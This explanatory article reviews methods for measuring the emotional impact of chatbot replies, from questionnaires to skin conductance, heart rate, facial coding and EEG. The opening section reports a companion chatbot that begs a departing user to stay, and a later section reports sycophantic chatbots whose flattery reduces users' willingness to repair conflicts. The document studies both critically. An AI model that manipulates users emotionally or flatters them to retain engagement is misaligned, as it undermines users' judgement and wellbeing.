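# Measuring the emotional impact of AI responses without relying on self-report

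## Emotional impact and what it means to measure it

The emotional impact of an AI response is the difference between a person's emotional state after the response and what it would have been without it. Researchers mostly study it through self-report, in which people state or rate their feelings. They can also record sweating, heartbeat, facial movement or voice, log what people do next, have trained readers label the conversation, or run a classifier over the text. These methods can produce quite different results for the same response.

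Suppose a woman has been talking for fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. When she types that she is leaving, it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She stays ten more minutes and afterwards rates the chat as pleasant. The chatbot's reply is real. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found it in their audit of commercial apps and tested it on volunteers, as reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Their experiment let people stay for up to ten minutes after the reply, and the average was 42 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye.

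The available measures don't establish how the reply affected the user. The app's log contains ten minutes of extra use, which a product team might take for enjoyment, but she may have spent that time politely trying to leave. Her rating also seems to suggest enjoyment, but she rated the whole chat, which was mostly the quarter of an hour before the reply arrived. A sensor on her palm might have detected a burst of sweating when she read the reply, but that would fit guilt, alarm or amusement equally well. A trained reader would probably label the reply manipulative, without knowing how she took it.

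### The parts of an emotion

Psychologists disagree about what emotions are, but Sander points out in *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions* that the main rival schools all treat an emotion as having several parts. Klaus Scherer's influential component process model has five: an appraisal of what an event means for the person's concerns, a bodily change, an urge to act, an expression in face or voice, and a felt experience. Michalska and Díaz (2025) give the example of fear in *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*. A frightened person judges that there is a threat, becomes physically aroused, looks afraid and wants to get away.

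Different measures capture different parts of an emotion. Self-report captures the felt experience and, with the right questions, some of the appraisal. Sensors on the skin or chest capture the bodily change, while cameras and microphones capture expression. Behavioural measures, which record what a person does, come closest to capturing the urge to act, but only indirectly, since someone can badly want to leave and still stay out of courtesy. Labels on a transcript are even less direct, and if they cover only the chatbot's side, they don't capture any part of the user's emotion.

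This matters because the parts often don't rise and fall together. Michalska and Díaz report that many studies find weak or no agreement between bodily and felt responses. Some researchers expect the parts to line up only when an emotion is intense, and others think they normally diverge because people constantly regulate what they feel. Feelings during a text chat are presumably mild most of the time, so there is little reason to expect close agreement.

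The practical danger is inferring a specific emotion from a bodily sign, such as fear from sweat, which Sander calls a wrong reverse inference. Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, consider skin conductance a reliable and valid measure of bodily activation, but it also responds to novelty and deep breathing and cannot distinguish one emotion from another. Larsen and Fredrickson (1999), in *Measurement issues in emotion research*, had already concluded more generally that emotions are linked to their measures only probabilistically, and advised researchers to collect several measures and check them against each other.

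### Valence and arousal

Many researchers place feelings on two axes instead of naming emotions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or calm the person is, whether or not the feeling is pleasant. The scheme goes back to the psychologist James Russell. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives examples of each combination: excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and calm, anxiety is unpleasant and activated, and sadness or lethargy is unpleasant and calm.

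The woman's rating of "pleasant" indicates valence but not arousal, the palm sensor indicates only arousal, and the ten minutes recorded in the log indicate neither.

The wording of a rating scale can mix pleasantness with arousal. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asked users of a stress-support chatbot to rate their arousal from calm to tense, whereas the standard scale runs from calm to excited. Tension is unpleasant, so a falling score partly reflects people feeling better as well as calmer. The two axes also miss some differences between emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but a chatbot that makes people angry has a different problem from one that frightens them.

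### Emotion, mood, wellbeing and attachment

Winkler and Appel define an emotion as a response to something in particular. A mood lasts longer, is more diffuse and need not be about anything. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that *affect* is the umbrella term for emotions, moods, and bare pleasure and displeasure. Wellbeing changes more slowly still. It is a person's general condition over weeks or months, which researchers assess with questionnaires on things like depression, anxiety and loneliness. If a user feels a pang of guilt at a chatbot's plea, that is an emotion, and if she is out of sorts for the rest of the evening, that is a mood. Neither necessarily affects her wellbeing a month later.

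Different measures of emotional impact can give very different results in the same experiment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a language model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and relationship-seeking and others cold and formal, then assigned people to versions at random. People with the warm versions felt 2.5 percentage points more positive after a conversation than people with the cold ones, but were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Emotional health at the end of the month did not differ between the groups. Depending on which of these outcomes they measured, a researcher could truthfully report that warmth improves feelings, deepens dependence, or has no effect.

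Sadness at parting is one sign of attachment, but the term has a stricter meaning in developmental psychology. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, draw on the attachment theory that John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed to describe the tie between children and their caregivers. An attached person seeks out a particular figure for comfort when distressed (a safe haven), explores more confidently because that figure is available (a secure base), and protests at separation. Khan and Blagrove argue that heavy use or long hours cannot establish any of this, so by their standard the woman's ten minutes are not evidence of attachment.

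Much published work would fail the same test. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) tracked attachment over five weeks by asking participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel attached to [name of the AI]". Their answers show whether they think the word "attached" describes them, whatever they take it to mean. Khan and Blagrove acknowledge that other reviewers set the strict definition aside because it would exclude most of the weaker ties that people form with machines. Those weaker ties may well deserve study, but the evidence and alarm about strong attachment shouldn't be carried over to them.

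### Impact as a comparison

Impact is a claim about cause, and a rating taken after a conversation cannot support it alone. Let *Y₁* be how the woman feels after the plea, and *Y₀* how she would have felt at the same moment if the chatbot had simply said goodbye. The impact is *Y₁ − Y₀*. Nobody can observe both. What researchers can observe is her feeling beforehand, *B*, and the change from before to after splits like this:

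*Y₁ − B* = (*Y₁ − Y₀*) + (*Y₀ − B*)

The term *Y₀ − B* is how much she would have changed anyway. To remove it, researchers give other people a different reply, or no chatbot, and compare the groups' averages. If they assign people at random, any other differences between the groups should be due to luck.

The stress-support study shows why the second group matters. Half of its 60 participants used a chatbot that remembered data from a ring they wore (sleep, heart rate, activity), and half used one that remembered only past conversations. Valence rose by about half a point per chat on a nine-point scale with the ring-informed chatbot and by about 0.8 with the other, and the difference was not significant, so the rise can't be credited to the ring data. It is also unclear whether either chatbot helped, because there was no group without one. All participants had recalled a stressful event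 just before the first rating, so some recovery was likely anyway.

Bodily measures have the same problem. Heart rate in the ring group averaged 76 beats per minute during chats and about 80 in the hours before and after. People probably sit still to type, which could explain the lower rate. Shimgekar and colleagues had no heart data from the other group and did not adjust for activity. They decline to attribute the drop to the chatbot.

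How people already felt can also be mistaken for an effect. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% over four weeks in the ring group and by 3.6% in the other, again without a significant difference. The ring group had started out more stressed, and unusually high scores tend to fall back towards the average when people answer again (regression to the mean). The groups were not randomly assigned either. People joined one or the other according to the flyer they answered, the supply of rings and quotas. App logs have a similar problem. De Freitas and colleagues found that farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the users who receive a farewell reply were more engaged before it arrived.

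The size of an impact also always depends on what it is compared with. De Freitas and colleagues compared the plea with a kindly goodbye in one experiment. Because that goodbye had some emotional pull of its own, they used a flat "Okay. That's all for now" in another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using the companion app Replika with an activity without AI. A warm chatbot could easily be better for people than a cold one and still be worse for them than using neither.

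How empathic a reply looks is also different from its emotional impact. Outside raters tend to judge AI-written messages of support more empathic than human ones, but they are not the people in need of support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random, so many didn't get the one they chose. Human and AI partners were both instructed to be supportive and empathetic. Recipients rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen AI. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a pilot for a physical-activity coach in which the version designed without empathy got higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction. Some participants described that version as sympathetic.

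### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated or when another rater applies it. For human coders, researchers often report it as kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance. For questionnaires, they also check whether each person gives similar answers to questions meant to measure the same thing, usually with a coefficient called alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency. To measure a company's legal exposure, De Freitas and colleagues asked whether it was liable for its chatbot's message and whether it deserved to be sued. Alpha was 0.28, evidently because many people thought a firm could be liable without deserving a lawsuit, so the researchers analysed the two answers separately.

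Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is claimed to capture. A timer can record very reliably how long a user stays after saying goodbye, but that time is not a valid measure of enjoyment, because people also stay out of curiosity, annoyance or good manners.

Feelings can't be observed directly, so researchers judge a measure's validity by how it relates to other measures. Convergent validity means that two measures of the same thing agree. Kirk's team let participants decide, at the end of the study, whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Those who did had reported more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9 on a 100-point scale), so the behavior and the rating seem to measure partly the same thing. But they are not interchangeable. Warm versions of the model raised sadness ratings, but the overall rate of goodbyes did not differ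 significantly between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

Discriminant validity means that measures of different things do not duplicate each other. In another farewell experiment, the chatbot kept a user from leaving by promising "one more thing". The promise raised curiosity ratings by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment ratings. This suggests that the two ratings were not both just measuring general liking, even though they were closely correlated across participants (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

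Both examples show why a correlation across people is not enough for an impact study, which depends on how the measures change. The correlation shows that people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, but not that a chatbot's reply will change both.

### Who needs the measurements

Clinicians need to know whether a supportive chatbot relieved a patient's distress or the distress passed on its own. Safety researchers want to detect manipulation, which influences people by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, and which its targets may not notice. Developers risk training on the wrong signal. They typically tune models on preferences that users express in single conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found that people considered the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

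In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York added another in October, restricting companion features for minors. According to the summary in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), its sponsor's memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad and make young users feel guilty to keep them talking. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act covers designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider is supposed to test for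 a harm that may emerge only over time.

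## Asking people how they feel

Questionnaires are cheap and easy to give to thousands of people at once.

### The main instruments

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is a list of 20 words for feelings. People rate how much they feel each one, such as "upset" or "enthusiastic", from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely), and researchers add up the ratings for the ten positive and ten negative words separately. The positive words are mostly energetic ones like "excited" and "alert", and "calm" isn't on the list. A chatbot that soothes someone might therefore lower their rating for "nervous" without changing their positive total.

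The Self-Assessment Manikin uses pictures instead. People report valence by picking a point, often one of nine, along a row of cartoon figures that runs from a smile to a frown. Two more rows cover arousal and dominance (how much in control the person feels). According to *The Clock'N Test as a Possible Measure of Emotions*, pictures avoid some of the problems that word lists cause with children and across cultures. Both instruments still depend heavily on self-awareness, and instructions and expectations can bias the answers.

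A momentary rating can be a single question, such as "How do you feel right now?", with a slider from 0 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant). Researchers often ask it just before and after a chat. They can also send prompts to people's phones throughout the day, which psychologists call ecological momentary assessment.

Loneliness and dependence build up more slowly. The short UCLA loneliness scale has three questions, including "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", and the answer options are usually "hardly ever", "some of the time" and "often". No scale for dependence on a chatbot is as well established. Researchers tend to adapt questionnaires about needy relationships or compulsive internet use, so a user might rate agreement with a statement like "I would feel empty without it". A large study by OpenAI and MIT measured emotional dependence by questionnaire.

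### What self-report does well

Only the person having a feeling has direct access to it. The woman whose chatbot begged her to stay could probably have said whether she felt guilty or amused. Iris Mauss and Michael Robinson concluded in their 2009 review, *Measures of emotion*, that self-reports of current feelings are more valid than self-reports of remembered ones. That favours a rating slider straight after a chat over a questionnaire at the end of the month.

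Inaccurate answers don't necessarily spoil an experiment either. Suppose each rating *R* is the true feeling *F* plus an error *E*. If 1 marks the group that got the AI response and 0 the group that didn't, the difference between their averages is:

*R₁ − R₀* = (*F₁ − F₀*) + (*E₁ − E₀*)

If everyone overstates their happiness by the same amount, the errors cancel when groups are compared. Errors that differ between groups bias the comparison. They typically arise because the chatbot, or just knowing they were given one, changes how people answer.

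### How the answers go wrong

**Memory.** People looking back tend to overestimate both their good and bad feelings compared with what they reported at the time, according to research summarised in *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* compared retrospective questionnaires with momentary prompts about rumination (going over the same troubling thoughts again and again) in four digital mental health trials. People who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.47. But changes in the two scores were almost unrelated (0.03 to 0.20, none significant), probably partly because the change scores were unreliable. Still, a trial could reach different conclusions about the same programme depending on which questions it used. Studies that run for weeks are the most exposed to this problem.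 For example, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a wellbeing app using the UCLA loneliness scale, which asks how often people feel lonely, a question they can only answer from memory.

Many people would be embarrassed to admit that they depend on a chatbot. If a warm companion makes people more dependent, its users have more to hide than the comparison group, and a questionnaire will understate the effect. The OpenAI and MIT study runs this risk, as does any other study that measures dependence by asking people about it.

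People who rate their mood before and after talking to a supportive chatbot, as in the stress-support study by Shimgekar and colleagues, can easily guess which answer the researchers want. A waiting-list group doesn't solve the problem, because the people in it know they haven't had the treatment.

People can be honest about how they feel and still be wrong about what a message has done for them. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), participants read replies to accounts of verbal harassment and rated how able they felt to cope. The average was 5.45 after replies from a language model and 3.83 after replies from human experts. The difference is large, but the ratings measured confidence just after reading, when participants could not yet have known whether they would go on to cope better.

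Asking people how they feel can change how they feel. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* points out that people who have to rate their mood may start to wonder why they feel that way, and that they need to compare it with earlier moods to choose a number. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and fill in a survey after every session. Repeated exposure changed how close people felt to the AI more than the chatbot's access to personal information about them did. But every group answered the same questions each day, so the study can't separate the effect of exposure from any effect of the questions. The team also used software to detect personal disclosures in the messages, which required no extra questions. In their pilot, they noticed from reading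 the conversations that the model was escalating the emotional tone, and they rewrote its instructions.

### The same words under a different label

Studies consistently find that people rate AI-written support as more empathic than human-written support. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. But readers rate the same text lower when they think an AI wrote it.

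In the largest test, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants across nine studies received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. The researchers attributed some of the replies to humans. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Those who suspected that the human had used AI gave lower ratings, although nobody had suggested this to them.

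Other experiments varied the real author as well as the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 255 people saw advice labelled as AI-written and 245 saw advice labelled as human-written. The human label raised average ratings of quality from 3.60 to 3.91 and of emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41. Both increases were between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* used replies from ChatGPT and from physicians on an online forum. ChatGPT's replies had an average empathy rating of 3.25, compared with 2.60 for the physicians' replies. The label also had a large effect, and participants gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT replies that they believed a physician had written.

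The two effects can cancel out when labels are truthful. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did. But when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

The label effect doesn't seem to be a bias when people rate their feelings, because support may feel better when it comes from someone who cares. In that case, the lower rating for AI is accurate. A participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* said that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying", and annoyance is an emotional impact. Lower ratings of the *quality* of advice are harder to defend, since identical advice is equally good whoever wrote it. Experiments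 that hide the author probably overstate how good a chatbot makes people feel in ordinary use, when they know it is a chatbot.

### Advice that people like

A label can also change what people think of advice without changing how the advice affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users too much.

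In the first two studies, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

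Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, how good the advice was and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score combined three statements listed in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, including "I should apologize for what happened". The table shows how far the sycophantic group's ratings differed from the other group's, in points on a seven-point scale.

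| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

A developer who had only the quality ratings would pick the sycophantic model. Participants also said they were more likely to return to it.

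The second experiment put human and AI labels on identical replies. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points and trust in the adviser's morals by 1.09. It had no significant effect on willingness to repair or on feeling in the right, though 801 people may be too few to detect a small effect. Participants rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it seems to have influenced them about as much.

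Willingness to repair is also self-reported, so these results don't show that behaviour is a better measure than self-report. The answers may also be affected by the wish to look good. "I should apologize" is the decent answer, and people may feel less pressure to give it when a chatbot has just told them they did nothing wrong. The closest thing to behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who got the non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. This suggests that the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers, although writing a letter for a study is very different from apologising to a friend.

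Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral group, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They compared approving replies with critical ones instead, so some of the gap may come from the critical replies making people *more* willing to apologise. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so being less willing to apologise wasn't necessarily a worse judgement.

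### A trial that rests on self-report

Cachia and colleagues tested Flourish, an app built around an AI wellbeing coach, on 486 students at three US institutions. Half got the app for six weeks and the other half went on a waiting list. By week 6 the app group reported more positive feelings, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster with the app. Resilience and belonging also improved relative to the waiting list, but negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not.

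All of these outcomes are questionnaire scores. The students knew whether they had the app, and the researchers had introduced it to them as "science-based". The paper acknowledges that the students' expectations could explain some of the effects. Two of its authors work for the company that makes Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of chatbot farewells, advises the company and holds shares in it. The app also opens each session by asking users about their emotions, so the app group had far more practice at rating their feelings than the waiting list did.

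If the students had merely wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported less stress and anxiety too, but they didn't. The pattern of benefits was also plausible. The scale for positive feelings measured calm, wellbeing and vigour separately, and calm rose while vigour didn't change. The researchers might have missed that difference if they had used the PANAS.

As further support, Cachia and colleagues report that 58% of students described better wellbeing when asked what using the app had been like. Two coders agreed reasonably well when classifying these answers (kappa 0.63), but the answers came from the same students, who still knew they had been using a wellbeing app.

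Even the amount of use is self-reported. To protect privacy, the researchers collected no usage data from the company's servers, and students typed in the figures from a log on their phones. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days of use a week, but its averages for the three two-week periods range from 4.58 to 5.85 days, which is less than three days a week. Server logs would have resolved this discrepancy and shown whether heavier users improved more.

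A record of social contact, such as calls, messages or attendance at campus events, would have been a useful second measure for loneliness. The researchers suspect that the app helped by encouraging students to connect with other people. If contact had risen as loneliness fell, that explanation would look much stronger. If it hadn't, the students might still have felt less lonely, perhaps because of the chatbot's company, or they might just have been answering more cheerfully. Giving the control group an activity-tracking app without a coach would have helped to rule out the last possibility.

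### Whether self-report is the standard for everything else

Defenders of self-report can reasonably reply that researchers usually validate other measures of emotion against what people say they feel. For example, to check whether software can detect sadness in a voice, someone has to ask the speakers whether they were sad. So if self-report is untrustworthy, the alternatives would seem to be untrustworthy too.

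Physiological measurements get their emotional meaning from self-reports. Without any reports, a rise in skin conductance would show only that someone was sweating more. But a measure can still be better than the reports used to check it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and later used them to correct those sensations, for instance when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice. Similarly, researchers can calibrate a sensor where self-report is most reliable, when feelings are strong, questions are immediate and people have nothing to be embarrassed about, and then use it where self-report is less reliable. The calibration may not carry over to the mild feelings of a text chat, so researchers have to test that separately.

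The defence also doesn't cover outcomes that matter in themselves, regardless of what the person felt, such as whether someone apologised to a friend. And "validated against self-report" doesn't specify which kind of report. In the four digital mental health trials, momentary and retrospective answers hardly agreed on who had changed, so a sensor that tracked one perfectly would look almost useless when judged by the other.

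## What signals from the body, face and voice can show

Sensors can record a person's reaction while they read a chatbot's reply, without interrupting them. The signals differ in how quickly they respond and in whether they reflect arousal or valence. All of them also change for reasons unrelated to emotion. The times in the table are approximate.

| Signal | Time needed | Mostly follows | What else changes it |
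|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodermal activity | 1–3 seconds to begin | Arousal | Heat, deep breaths, movement, speech, surprise |
| Heart rate | Seconds | Arousal and valence, both loosely | Posture, typing, speech, breathing |
| Heart rate variability | A minute or more of recording | How the nervous system regulates the heart | Breathing, speech, age, fitness |
| Salivary cortisol | 20–30 minutes to peak | Stress | Time of day, food, exercise, medication |
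| Pupil size | About a second | Arousal | Light, mental effort |
| Facial muscle activity | Under a second | Valence | Concentration, speech, politeness |
| Camera-based face reading | Under a second | Valence, loosely | Lighting, camera angle, concentration |
| Voice | A few seconds of speech | Arousal | Background noise, illness, the words themselves |
| EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) | A fraction of a second | Neither consistently | Blinks, jaw tension, mental effort |

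### Skin, heart and pupils

Arousal activates the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action and makes the palms and fingers sweat. Sweat is salty, so it helps the skin there conduct electricity. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* (Peeters, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the slowly changing level of conductance, which follows general arousal, from quick responses to particular events.

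A quick response usually begins one to three seconds after the event and peaks a few seconds later. Researchers can therefore link it to a few seconds of a chat if they know what the person was reading at the time. They won't know this if a 150-word reply appears all at once, so they can show it one sentence at a time or track the reader's eyes. They should also stop measuring before the person starts to type. Some people produce hardly any measurable responses, so a flat recording doesn't prove that a reply had no emotional effect.

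Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart, and the vagus nerve slows it down, sometimes within a beat. The heart also speeds up slightly as people breathe in and slows as they breathe out. A larger swing usually means that the vagus nerve is more active (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020, *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*). This swing accounts for much of heart rate variability, so anything that alters breathing, including talking, can affect the measure. Measuring heart rate variability takes a minute or more of clean recording, so it suits whole conversations better than single sentences.

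*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) classes heart rate as a signal of valence, and skin conductance and pupil size as signals of arousal. But heart rate seems to be a less reliable signal of valence than this implies. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies and found that heart rate rose by about half a standard deviation in anger and fear, and by about a third in both happiness and sadness. A faster heartbeat after a reply is therefore weak evidence of whether the reply was pleasant.

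Movement strongly affects heart rate, and Zaehringer and colleagues note that giving a speech activates the sympathetic nervous system more than looking at pictures does. Studies of voice assistants therefore need a comparison group that also talks. Zaehringer and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who suppressed their reactions to something unpleasant showed more sympathetic activity but reported feeling no different. If a user stays polite to an irritating chatbot, some of their sweating may therefore come from the effort of hiding the irritation.

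Pupils widen with arousal within about a second, but they also widen when people think hard, so a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule might widen them without causing any emotion. Light is a bigger problem because it can change the pupil's diameter by several millimetres, whereas emotion and effort usually change it by less than one. Scrolling from a dark image to a white page could easily mask the reaction to the text, so laboratories keep the brightness of the screen and room constant.

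### Why cortisol is too slow for a single sentence

Cortisol is a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress. The brain signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands through the blood, and the cortisol then passes from the blood into the saliva. The level in saliva typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins and can take an hour or more to return to normal.

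Suppose a chatbot insults someone five minutes into a chat, apologises at minute eight and makes a joke at minute twelve. Any rise in cortisol from the insult would peak between minutes 25 and 35. By then, the apology, the joke and the rest of the conversation could also have affected the level. More samples would help only a little, because the effects of events a few minutes apart overlap almost completely. Skin conductance could separate the three messages, because each skin response takes only seconds.

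Cortisol also peaks roughly half an hour after waking and then falls for most of the day, so someone who chats at ten in the morning will probably have less of it afterwards even if the chat had no effect. Researchers can account for this by testing a comparison group at the same hour. This comparison can show whether a whole session was stressful, though an ordinary text chat may be too mild to raise cortisol.

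### Faces

Electrodes on the skin can detect facial muscle contractions too small to see. The muscle that furrows the brow tends to become more active when something is unpleasant, and the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth tends to become more active when something is pleasant. Facial muscle activity is therefore one of the few signals that indicate valence fairly directly. The measurement works best when people read in silence, since talking moves the same muscles, and the electrodes may make people self-conscious.

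Brow muscle activity may also be a good measure of whether a chatbot calms people down. Zaehringer and colleagues reviewed 78 studies in which participants tried to reduce negative emotions, for instance by reinterpreting what they saw. The effects on skin, heart, breathing and pupils were small and varied widely between studies. The effects on the brow muscle, and on how hard people blink when startled, were medium-sized and consistent. In some studies, however, researchers told participants to hide their feelings, so a more relaxed brow in those studies may only show that participants followed the instruction.

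Cameras can record facial movements without electrodes. Software can first look for "action units", which are small movements such as a raised inner brow, and then infer emotions from combinations of them. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for both steps in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. For action units, the software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing photographs. On everyday images, accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 competition between 38 programs. A stricter score, which penalises both missed movements and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was below 0.65. Newer software is probably better.

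People often don't make the expected face, and better software doesn't solve this problem with the second step. In one meta-analysis in the review, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional events, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that even among professional actors, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

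People can also make an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it. Barrett points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl when they concentrate, which is presumably common among people reading long chatbot answers. Most studies don't report how often an expression occurs when the matching emotion is absent, so nobody can work out how likely a scowling reader is to be angry.

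*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* studied reactions to 2,185 videos from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial movements in response to a video predicted the average reported experience very well, although individuals varied a lot. A researcher could use average facial movements to compare a few fixed chatbot replies by showing each one to hundreds of people. This would be much less useful in ordinary conversations, where each reply has only one reader.

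### Voice and brain activity

When people are aroused, they tend to tense the muscles of the larynx and push out more air, so their voices become higher and louder. They also often talk faster. Software can measure these changes from a few seconds of speech. But delight and fury can both make a voice high and loud, so pitch and volume are better guides to arousal than to valence. People also speak differently to machines, for instance more slowly and clearly if they expect to be misunderstood. Any vocal reaction to a spoken reply shows up only in the user's next turn, when it mixes with what the user is trying to say.

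EEG electrodes pick up the combined electrical activity of large groups of brain cells near the scalp, which changes within a fraction of a second. Researchers usually split the signal into frequency bands and compare their strength, but no band is a straightforward measure of valence or arousal. *Investigating Patterns for Self-Induced Emotion Recognition from EEG Signals* compared six emotions that people called up in themselves. The slower bands looked much the same for all six. The clearest differences were in the fast gamma band, partly at electrodes around the temples and forehead. Tense jaw and forehead muscles produce electrical activity in the same band and in the same places, so some of the difference could come from clenched teeth or a frown.

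### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether anger, fear and other basic emotions each have a characteristic pattern of bodily changes, which Siegel and colleagues call a fingerprint. Those who think they do allow for a little variation in the pattern, but expect it to be recognisable across people and situations. Lisa Feldman Barrett and others argue that the body prepares for whatever the situation requires. An angry person may shout, cry or sit rigidly still, and each needs different support from the heart and lungs. These researchers therefore expect bodily changes to vary a lot within each emotion and to overlap between emotions.

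Earlier reviews seemed to support the idea that each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint. Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies found that anger usually raises heart rate and reduces heart rate variability, according to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*. A 2011 meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench also claimed support for distinct emotions. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) is a critical reply to it. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig did not weight studies by size, and that Lench's team combined all the bodily measures into one score, which can't reveal a pattern.

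In one meta-analysis, no average bodily change was unique to one emotion. For example, quick skin conductance responses increased by 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations in anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Effects also varied widely between studies of the same emotion, and the method used to induce the emotion explained little of that variation.

Each emotion could still have a distinctive combination of signals, so the team trained software to sort study results into these five emotions and a neutral state. It got 76 of 241 cases right, or 31.5%. Picking one of the six at random would be expected to get 17% right, but 75 of the cases were anger, so a program that always answered "anger" would have done almost as well as the software. However, missing data weakened the test, because most studies had recorded only a few signals and the researchers had to estimate more than half of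 the values.

Those who argue that emotions have distinct bodily patterns reply that averaging over a whole film hides brief reactions. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, recorded eight bodily signals every second from 45 healthy older adults watching films chosen to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. They then used software to group similar moments without giving it information about which film was playing. This revealed five bodily states, each most common during a different film. The states typically lasted about 2.5 to 6 seconds.

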